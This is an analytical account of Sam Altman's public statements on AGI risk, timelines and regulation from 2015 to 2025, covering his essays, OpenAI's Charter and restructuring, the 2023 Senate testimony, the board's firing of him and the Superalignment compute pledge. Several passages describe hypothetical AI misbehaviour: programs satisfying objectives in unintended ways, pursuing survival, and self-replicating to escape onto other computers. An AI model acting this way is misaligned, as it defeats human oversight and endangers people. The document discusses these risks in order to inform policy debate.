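# Sam Altman's public statements on AGI risk, timelines and regulation, 2015 to 2026

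## 2015 to 2022: warning about superintelligence and founding a company to build it

Sam Altman is an American entrepreneur and investor who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He left Stanford University after two years to co-found Loopt, a location-sharing app, which he and his partners sold in 2012. He was later president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests small sums in very young companies, until 2019. In December 2015 he co-founded OpenAI with Elon Musk and others. He has been its chief executive since 2019, apart from a brief removal in 2023. He wrote about the dangers of AI before OpenAI existed, and he has continued to discuss how dangerous very capable AI is, when it will arrive and what governments should do about it.

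OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", though Altman has also used the term more loosely. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Altman called it superhuman machine intelligence, or SMI, in his early posts. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will exist. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People who expect a fast takeoff usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors.

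### The case for fear

In early 2015, while at Y Combinator, Altman published a two-part essay on his blog. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he called superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate. But a virus would probably leave some survivors, whereas SMI could kill everyone. He added that people already feared viruses.

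Altman argued that a machine could kill everyone without being hostile. Most goals could make use of resources that people are now using, so a sufficiently capable system that was indifferent to people might wipe them out while pursuing its goal. He compared this to washing one's hands, which kills bacteria without any ill will towards them. He added that developers usually give a program a "fitness function", a quantity for it to maximize, and that someone will probably try "survive and reproduce" one day. Even if nobody does, survival is a useful step towards many other goals. Altman had also learned in Stanford's AI lab that programs often satisfy their fitness functions in ways nobody predicted. Much of this reasoning is familiar from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Altman recommended to his readers.

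Altman wrote that people were improving software and computing power exponentially, and that software that improves itself would add a second exponential. Progress might therefore look slow for years and then "all of a sudden go vertical", too quickly for anyone to keep control.

Altman supported this step less well than the one before. He gave no growth rates and no evidence that self-improvement would compound in this way, and he conceded in a parenthesis that the change might be so gradual that people would barely notice it. He pointed out that human brains look much like chimpanzee brains yet do very different things, and suggested that perhaps a small number of algorithms produce intelligence when they have enough computing power. If so, researchers could be one algorithm away from it, or they could be completely off track. Altman concluded that it was hard to hold a strong opinion on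 whether SMI was ten or a hundred years off, and he criticized people who agreed that it would be dangerous but felt sure that it was distant.

### Five rules for governments

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman proposed five rules for regulating superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). He generally thought that governments over-regulate technology, but he made an exception where human survival was at stake. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because so much seemed to depend on what happened with the first SMI. He wanted a new agency to regulate it because he thought the US government had lost the technology industry's trust.

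1. Governments should watch progress. They would look for groups anywhere in the world that were training an SMI or seemed to be getting help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how.
2. Developers should work under safeguards. Past "a certain checkpoint", the law might require computers with no network connection, human approval for each round of self-improvement, and outside review of parts of the code.
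3. The first SMI should operate under fixed constraints. It must cause no direct or indirect harm to humanity, it must detect other SMIs under development without acting against them, and it must otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. Governments should fund the research of groups that comply, and safety research above all.
5. Governments should work out a longer-term plan for living alongside SMI. The most optimistic version Altman could think of was some merger of humans and machines.

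An agency could start work on the first of these rules immediately. Altman proposed something like the second again in 2023, when he asked Congress to license powerful models, though he had not been very hopeful about the original version because he expected it to catch only accidental errors. The third would make solving an open research problem a legal requirement, and Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement it.

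In the same post, Altman considered the worry that regulation would slow the United States down and let another country get there first, but thought "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to overcome the American lead. He wrote that SMI was "probably still decades away". In a footnote, he suggested that readers make their own guess by asking when computers will be able to simulate the brain's roughly 500 trillion signals a second, a figure based on about 100 trillion synapses and neurons that fire about five times a second. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded its rival Anthropic.

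### The "end of the world" remark

Altman said his most quoted sentence on AI in early June 2015, when Airbnb vice-president Mike Curtis interviewed him on stage at a conference held by Airbnb. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, quoted him as saying "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and adding that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* has the looser, more conversational wording "probably, most likely, sort of".

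Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, judged the remark to be at least partly in jest, and its second half is plainly a punchline. Tom's Guide denies that it was a forecast at all, which is hard to reconcile with what Altman had written a few months earlier. In the second blog post, he mentioned the good outcomes that SMI might bring and then said that, in his opinion, they were "not the default case". Weinberger reported that, in the interview where he made the remark, Altman also said that in President Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

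### Why start a laboratory?

By then Altman was already planning an AI project of his own. On May 25, 2015, he emailed Musk to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the staff would be paid like those at a successful startup, and the project would "aggressively support all regulation". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

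The email is only a few lines long and leaves out a step in the argument. If nobody can stop AI, somebody will build it, but another well-funded competitor would make the outcome safer only if it were more careful than Google and did not cause Google to hurry. Altman argued for neither condition. A second email, of June 24, shows that he gave the laboratory priority over regulation. In the excerpt in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he proposed holding back a public letter on regulation, which he and Musk had been discussing, until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed.

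OpenAI announced itself on December 11, 2015, as a nonprofit with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges (OpenAI, 2015). It later said the nonprofit had received a total of less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors (OpenAI, 2024). The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", encouraged their researchers to publish, and declined to guess when human-level AI would come.

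At the launch, the journalist Steven Levy asked Altman whether OpenAI would also empower Dr. Evil by giving its work to everyone. Altman replied that most people are good and together restrain the few who are not, and that "many, many AIs" would likewise work to stop the occasional bad actor. He said the real danger was a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it.

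The blogger Scott Alexander quoted this exchange in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* and argued that the reply works only if takeoff is slow and AI is easy to control. In a fast takeoff, one system would get far ahead before the others could have any effect. Alexander drew on evolution to argue that a small change in design can bring an enormous increase in ability. It took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He also objected that Altman and Levy both discussed who would "use" a superintelligence, as though its owner could control it. If the owner can't, it makes little difference whether the owner is good or evil. Publishing everything would then make matters worse, because a careless developer might download the design for a dangerous system and switch it on while a careful one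 held off building it until the tests were done.

An analogy with evolution cannot establish how fast software will improve, and Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan made sense in a slow, controllable world. But Altman could not easily dismiss the objection, because his own first post compared human and chimpanzee brains and predicted that progress might go vertical. His second post treated the first SMI as the most important one. If that is right, it is hard to see how the many later ones could counter it.

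### From the Charter to the capped-profit company

OpenAI first published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018. The company had by then moved some way towards Alexander's position on openness, writing in the Charter that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The definition of AGI given earlier also comes from the Charter. It came to matter commercially because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft long provided that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI was achieved (Willison, 2026).

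The most unusual part is OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

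The Charter names nobody to estimate the odds or to decide whether a rival is safety-conscious, so presumably OpenAI would do both. The promise does not cover a careless rival, the case that worried Alexander, so OpenAI would keep racing against one. The promise survived the company's later restructuring, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer. But it is missing from *Our principles*, which Altman (2026) published under his own name. There he wrote only that OpenAI expects periods of working with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further.

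OpenAI first applied its new caution on February 14, 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word on 8 million web pages. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 99 to 8.6. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), Amodei and six colleagues wrote that OpenAI would withhold the full model of 1.5 billion parameters because it feared that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI instead released a version with 117 million parameters, followed in May by one with 345 million, and gave the larger versions to selected partners. It staged the release so that people could study each size before the next came out. OpenAI knew that others could reproduce the work and hoped mainly to gain time for discussion. It also asked governments to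 measure the progress of AI capabilities, much as Altman had in his first rule.

*How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of OpenAI's follow-up report, counts five groups that had replicated the full model and notes that OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already released. OpenAI released the full model that November. Altman wrote in 2026 that the worry was "misplaced" in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive models so that society and the developer can learn from each.

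Meanwhile, the nonprofit had run short of money for its ambitions. OpenAI (2019) announced on March 11 that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, to raise them. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million stake, in TechCrunch's example, could return up to $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors also signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost their money as a result.

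When OpenAI launched in 2015, it presented its freedom from the need for financial return as an advantage. It gave up some of that freedom under the new structure, which was closer to what Altman had first described to Musk, with a nonprofit on top and startup-style rewards for the people working under it.

### Two forecasts

Altman's 2017 essay *The Merge* took up the last of his five rules. He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley about when humans and machines would merge, or when machines would surpass humans, fell between 2025 and 2075. He named no year himself, but thought the merge would probably come sooner than most people expected. He called it "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict. Otherwise, he wrote, humanity might serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader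 is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing left to do). Altman still thought nobody could stop superhuman AI, and he called for worldwide coordination. But his expected pace had changed, and he now described the merge as a gradual process that had already begun with phones and social media feeds. His reply to Levy had also depended on the process being gradual.

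In "Moore's Law for Everything", published on March 16, 2021, Altman (2021) turned to the economic effects of AI. He predicted that computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions within ten. In the decades after that, they would do almost everything, including making scientific discoveries. As in his 2015 posts, he expected smart machines to help people make smarter ones, but he now presented this loop mainly as a source of wealth. He warned that labour would lose its value, leaving most people worse off unless policy changed.

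His remedy was an American Equity Fund. Each year the government would tax companies above a certain size at 2.5 percent of their market value, payable in shares, and all privately held land at 2.5 percent of its value, payable in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive an annual payment in cash and shares. Altman put American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in a decade and that the tax would reduce their value by 15 percent. A 2.5 percent tax on the resulting $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, close to Altman's figure of $13,500 a year. The full rates would apply only once the economy had grown by 50 percent from the day the law passed. The last 50 percent rise had taken 13 years, but Altman expected growth to be "extremely rapid" once AI began to arrive.

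## 2023: asking for licences and an international agency

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In January 2023, Connie Loizos of StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, asked Altman for the best and worst cases for AI. He called the best case "so unbelievably good that it's hard for me to even imagine" and said the bad case was "lights out for all of us" (Jackson, 2023, *The CEO of the company behind AI chatbot says the worst-case scenario*).

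*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* includes the sentences around the remark. Altman told Loizos that he could see accidental misuse most clearly, and that it was "impossible to overstate the importance of AI safety and alignment work". He also complained that traditional safety thinkers reveal a lot about themselves when they describe AGI, since it is not as if the AI "wakes up and decides to be evil". But the usual worry doesn't require an evil machine, and Altman's own argument in 2015 was about one that kills people out of indifference.

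### Release early, and soon

On February 24, 2023, Altman set out OpenAI's strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that OpenAI would operate as if the risks of AGI were existential, and he defended iterative deployment as the way to handle them. In his view, most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so he did not trust plans made without real-world experience. He argued that releasing each model while the stakes were still fairly low would let people see its benefits and faults for themselves and give governments time to write rules. OpenAI would learn too, because its best safety work had come from its most capable models. Altman hoped this would minimize situations in which developers have "one shot to get it right".

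AGI might come soon or late, and takeoff might be slow or fast. In a paragraph reproduced in the LessWrong thread *Sam Altman*, Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest of these four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". A slow takeoff would leave more time to study the systems and adapt, but it is less obvious why anyone worried about AI should want AGI soon.

Altman's main reason was what researchers call a compute overhang, meaning spare computing power that a developer could use as soon as somebody worked out how to build AGI. Suppose the first AGI needs $10 billion worth of chips. If that is about as much as anyone can buy, nobody can build a system ten times larger until there are new chip factories and power stations. If researchers stop for a decade while chips become ten times cheaper, the same AGI costs $1 billion, and its developer can build the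 larger one almost at once. On this argument, delaying AGI makes the eventual takeoff faster. Altman added that shorter timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination", but did not explain why.

One reader in the thread pointed out that reaching AGI early could also leave an overhang. In early 2023 nobody was spending anywhere near the maximum on training, so a developer that reached AGI then could have scaled it up a great deal just by spending more. Another asked why someone worried about spare computing power would raise money for chip manufacturing, as Altman later did. The original argument also assumes that chips will improve at about the same rate whatever AI companies do, although those companies pay for a growing share of the chips.

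Altman also wrote in the post that efforts like OpenAI's should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. He added that "at some point" it might be important to get an independent review before training a system, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. He wanted public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model, and he expected that developers would need to slow down together "at critical junctures". He promised that OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans if the risks of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. He did not say what would count as a critical juncture, or who would decide whether the risks outweighed the benefits.

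Scott Alexander, who had criticized OpenAI's openness in 2015, responded on Astral Codex Ten with *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat, while continuing to pump oil until then. He still thought OpenAI's promises were worth having, and suggested that the company make them firmer by naming the events that would trigger them.

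### Did ChatGPT start a race?

Altman had shown a draft of the post to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. Soares later published his comments alongside the final wording. He welcomed the sentence about treating the risks as existential, but doubted that releasing weak systems would help much with the dangerous ones. He expected a sharp change in what AI could do, and thought developers would get only one attempt at handling it, however many chatbots they had released beforehand. He also wrote that capabilities were so far ahead of alignment that researchers would need many years to catch up even if progress on capabilities stopped. He thought iterative deployment looked like a rationalization for continuing with the enjoyable work.

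Altman revised the draft to speak of minimizing "one shot" scenarios rather than avoiding them, and he added that safety progress needed to rise relative to capability progress. Soares thought Altman had accommodated other people's views without changing his own. They disagree about whether lessons from weak systems will apply to much stronger ones, and nobody could settle that in 2023 by looking at ChatGPT.

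Alexander's objection holds even without a sharp change. If the point of gradual release is to let society adapt, he argued, a developer should release one model, then wait until people have adapted to it and researchers have learned what they can before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and it was about to announce GPT-4. The forecast date for superintelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from about 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, but if they were right, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty. He was not persuaded by the argument that a careful company needs a lead so that it can slow down later, because Google, Facebook and Anthropic had matched OpenAI's language models within months.

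Altman had told Loizos that outside developers had been able to use the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months before the chatbot's release, and that he had expected one of them to build something similar. So ChatGPT was not a leap in capability, but this only partly answers the charge, because companies also race when they see that customers want something, and OpenAI had just shown them that. In May the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus told senators that the contest between search engines had "forced Alphabet to rush out products and deemphasize safety".

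In March 2023 Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than a thousand others signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* quotes their complaint that developers were "locked in an out-of-control race". Altman did not sign. At an MIT event on April 13, he said the letter was missing "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). An early version had wrongly stated that OpenAI was training GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he thought the signatories had overlooked safety problems in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. Gizmodo quoted him as agreeing that "the safety bar has got to increase" as systems improve.

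In May he gave the Senate a better reason for opposing a pause. He said that a pause of a few months leaves open what happens afterwards, and that he would rather have standards a model must pass before training. He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and need to stop, but he saw no reason yet to hold off training the next model. His objection to a deadline is reasonable, but the standards he preferred did not exist as law, and several signatories wanted the six months to write them.

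### The Senate hearing

Altman testified on May 16, 2023, before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license every project above a set level of capability and could revoke licences. His second proposal was safety tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. His third was audits by independent experts, so that the public would not have to rely on the company or the agency. When Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such an agency, Altman replied that he loved his current job.

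Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to set a threshold for licensing would be by the amount of computing power used in training, though regulators would have to keep adjusting the figure as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, and suggested covering models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could license something so vast, he answered that he wanted licences for models as they approached AGI, not for what they could do at the time.

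IBM wanted less demanding rules than these, and its witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI. Marcus supported an agency and proposed a review like the one for new drugs before any company released a system to 100 million people. Altman was a little more cautious in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), than in person. He asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", and registration could mean little more than telling the government that a model exists. When he returned to the Senate in 2025, he argued against making companies wait for government approval.

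The hearing's chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman did not correct this odd reading. When asked for his biggest nightmare, he talked about employment and said that he was optimistic. A few minutes later, Marcus said that he did not think jobs were Altman's worst fear and that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal let Altman respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He added, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

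Marcus later told the senators that anyone sitting next to Altman could see he was sincere about these fears. But when asked under oath for the worst case, Altman had given a much vaguer answer than he gave Loizos in January, and had not mentioned extinction.

### An atomic agency for AI

Altman was more direct six days later in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote of "the possibility of existential risk" and compared superintelligence to nuclear energy. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. In 2015 Altman had described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably still decades away".

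They proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would have to admit inspectors, undergo audits and pass safety tests. The agency could also restrict how widely a company deployed a system and set security requirements for it. It would track the use of computing power and electricity, which is hard to hide. Individual countries would decide questions such as what an AI may say. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and national governments could follow.

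The leading developers would also need to coordinate. Governments might merge them into one project, or everyone might agree to limit the growth of AI capability at the frontier "to a certain rate per year". In February Altman had suggested limiting the growth of computing power. Inspectors can count chips, but there was no agreed way to measure how much more capable one model was than another. The three founders didn't specify a rate or a way to measure capability.

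At the Senate hearing, Altman had conceded that asking for a global body "sounds naive", but argued that the United States had leverage because very few companies could supply or use the necessary chips. That is probably the strongest argument for the comparison with the IAEA, since inspectors need something scarce to inspect, but it does not show that China would agree to inspections. Altman told Lindsey Graham, who had raised China, that the controls needed global effect but not necessarily a world organization.

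The founders considered not building superintelligence at all. They rejected the idea partly because of the benefits they expected, and partly because stopping everyone would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. An agency that finds every large training run would also need a good deal of surveillance, but less, because inspectors looking for the few largest projects have an easier job than a government trying to stop all of them permanently, including those that get cheaper each year.

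On May 30 Altman signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that he had criticized the pause letter for lacking nuance and had now signed something only 22 words long. Unlike the pause letter, which would have stopped OpenAI from training its next model, the extinction statement committed its signatories to no policy, so people who disagreed about policy could sign it together.

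### Who would gain from licensing?

Large companies can afford a licence more easily than small ones. At the hearing, Marcus warned that regulators might produce something like "greenwashing", with so much paperwork that "only the big players can do it". Senator Josh Hawley added that American agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, which economists call regulatory capture. Neither accused Altman of wanting this, but in October 2023 Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on social media that Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were attempting regulatory capture. Meta also had an interest, because it gave away its models' weights and a licensing rule might have made that difficult.

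Altman replied by pointing to the exemption for less capable models. He told the Senate that the pressure "should be on us" and on Google, and that one danger of an agency was that it might make rules OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. In *Governance of superintelligence*, he and his co-founders argued that companies and open-source projects should be allowed to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits.

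This exemption answers the crudest version of the charge, because a start-up with a small model would not need a licence. But a start-up would have to cross the threshold to become a serious rival to OpenAI, and it would then lose the exemption, so an incumbent could still benefit from the rule. Altman himself said that few companies would be able to train the leading models, and he saw some benefit in that because regulators would have fewer companies to watch.

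The exemption also covered the products OpenAI was selling. The founders wrote that the risks of "today's systems" were in line with those of other internet technologies and that society's likely approaches to them seemed appropriate. In May 2023, then, Altman was asking for ordinary rules for these products and strict rules only for systems that nobody had built.

The European Union was about to regulate AI systems that OpenAI was already selling. On May 24, two days after the governance post, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He worried that the draft might class general models such as GPT-4 as high-risk, which would bring heavier duties. On May 26 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave. On June 20 Billy Perrigo reported in Time, using documents from the European Commission,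 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the high-risk class. The text that the European Parliament had just adopted did not treat such systems as inherently high-risk, but it placed separate duties on their developers.

These events show that OpenAI resisted when a legislature proposed binding rules that would constrain it in the near future. Blumenthal had told the witnesses that he knew this pattern from other industries, which say they are "all in favor of rules, but not those rules". The proposals Altman supported that spring would have placed no burden on OpenAI until it built something much stronger, and Congress did not enact them. The events do not fit a simple story of regulatory capture very well, because a company that wanted heavy rules to burden its competitors should have welcomed the high-risk label, which OpenAI worked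 to avoid. Nor do they show that Altman was insincere about superintelligence, since he had said openly that he wanted the strict rules only above the threshold.

### The board fires Altman

Altman also presented OpenAI's own structure as a safeguard that did not depend on governments acting quickly. In his written testimony he had pointed to the nonprofit's control of the business and to its mostly independent board. Microsoft had invested billions but had "no board seat" and did not control the company. On June 22, 2023, at a conference in San Francisco, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked him why the public should trust him. He answered that no one person should be trusted with this technology, and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

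On November 17 the board fired Altman. It said, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job, and that they no longer had confidence in him. Four of the six directors had voted to remove him: Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Brockman lost his post as chairman of the board and resigned from the company the same day.

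Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the removal. Employees may have had a financial motive as well as loyalty, since OpenAI was preparing a share sale, at a valuation of about $86 billion, in which they could cash in some of their equity. Late on November 21 the company announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed on a three-member board with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair and the economist Larry Summers.

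The board could fire Altman, as he had said in June, and it did, but it could not keep him out for a week. The directors' authority came from the nonprofit's legal documents, which could not stop employees from leaving or Microsoft from hiring them. Microsoft made the difference without a board seat. The directors also weakened their position by refusing to explain their decision, which left employees with no reason to side with them.

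Toner gave a fuller account in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she published a research paper he disliked. According to Toner, two executives described their experiences with Altman to the board in October 2023 and supplied screenshots and other documents. Taylor responded that he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, and pointed to an outside review.

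The law firm WilmerHale carried out that review for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary on March 8, 2024. The lawyers found that a "breakdown in trust" had led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. The new board declared its confidence in Altman and restored his board seat.

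Toner's account is compatible with much of this. If directors cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about safety processes, that is relevant to safety even if no particular product is in dispute. But OpenAI released only its own summary of the review. It did not publish the evidence, say which of Altman's statements the old board had considered misleading, or disclose whether the lawyers thought they were true.

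## 2024 to mid-2026: nearer timelines, milder warnings and lighter rules

### The 20 percent pledge

Two months after Altman regained his board seat, OpenAI lost both leaders of its main project on controlling superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. It had set up their Superalignment team in July 2023 to solve the core technical problems in four years, and had promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to the problem.

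Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. On May 17 Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". A few days later Fortune reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its computing budget had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

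OpenAI had worded the pledge loosely. It covered a share of the computing power secured by July 2023, spread over four years, so the company could have meant to deliver most of it later. But it dissolved the team after ten months. In early August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to allocating at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This misstated the original announcement, which described the work on superintelligence as an addition to OpenAI's work on the safety of current models. Under Altman's version, OpenAI could keep the promise by making ChatGPT safer, without allocating any computing power to work on superintelligence.

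### A few thousand days

On September 23, 2024, Altman (2024) wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days (!)". He said it could take longer, but he was confident it would arrive. From that date, 2,000 days would run to March 2030, 3,000 to December 2032 and 4,000 to September 2035. The forecast made headlines, but it was hardly nearer than the one in *Governance of superintelligence*, where he and his co-founders had thought it conceivable that AI would exceed experts in most fields by 2033. His main reason was that deep learning had worked and kept getting predictably better with scale. That is a reason to expect better models, but no one can derive a date from it without knowing how much better a superintelligence has to be.

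Altman's warnings had changed more than his timelines. The essay contains nothing like his earlier warning of "lights out for all of us". heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* highlights two of the essay's warnings, that if computing power stays scarce, people may fight wars over AI and it may become a tool for the rich. Both dangers come from having too little AI, and the remedy for both is to build more chips and power stations.

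Altman went further on December 4, in an interview with Andrew Ross Sorkin at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. The Verge's article *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* (2024) quotes him as guessing that AGI would come sooner than most people expect and "matter much less". He said many of the safety concerns that OpenAI and others had raised "don't come at the AGI moment". He expected the world to go on mostly as before at first, with a long stretch between AGI and superintelligence.

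Altman's claim that the world would go on in mostly the same way after AGI is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Such systems would soon change the world a great deal. Either Altman expected businesses to adopt them very slowly, or he was now using a weaker definition of AGI. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in a weaker definition, because Microsoft's rights to its technology were due to lapse once it reached AGI.

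A month later, Altman (2025) sounded more excited in his blog post "Reflections". He wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning its attention to superintelligence. He thought AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. At about the same time, he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's new presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

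On January 20 he tried to calm people down. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, traced the excitement to teasing posts by OpenAI employees and to the writer Gwern Branwen's theory that OpenAI's reasoning models might soon automate AI research. "Twitter hype is out of control again," Altman wrote. He said OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the following month, and he asked people to cut their expectations "100x". He had not contradicted himself, because knowing how to build AGI is different from having built it, but he had done a good deal to raise those expectations.

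### Why keep spending, and how fast is a takeoff?

In "Three Observations", published on February 9, 2025, Altman gave an economic argument for building ever larger systems. His first observation was that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. His second was that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. His third was that the social and economic value of each further step in intelligence is "super-exponential".

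Taken alone, the first observation describes diminishing returns, because intelligence (I) grows only as the logarithm of resources (R), or I = log R. The third observation offsets this by claiming that value grows faster than exponentially with intelligence. If value grew only exponentially, as e^(kI) for some constant k, it would equal R^k, a fixed power of what developers spend. Faster growth eventually exceeds every such power, so a larger investment always looks worthwhile in the end. Altman concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. He cited scaling laws for the first observation and falling prices for the second, but he offered no evidence for the third, on which his conclusion depends.

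The danger he discussed most in that post was political. He expected some "major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety" to be unpopular, but he wanted to lean towards giving individuals more power over the technology. The other likely path he saw was authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance.

On June 10, 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He said scientists were already telling OpenAI that AI made them two or three times more productive, and that AI was helping to build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" because no system was yet rewriting its own code without people. If AI could eventually do a decade's research in a year or a month, he added, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different.

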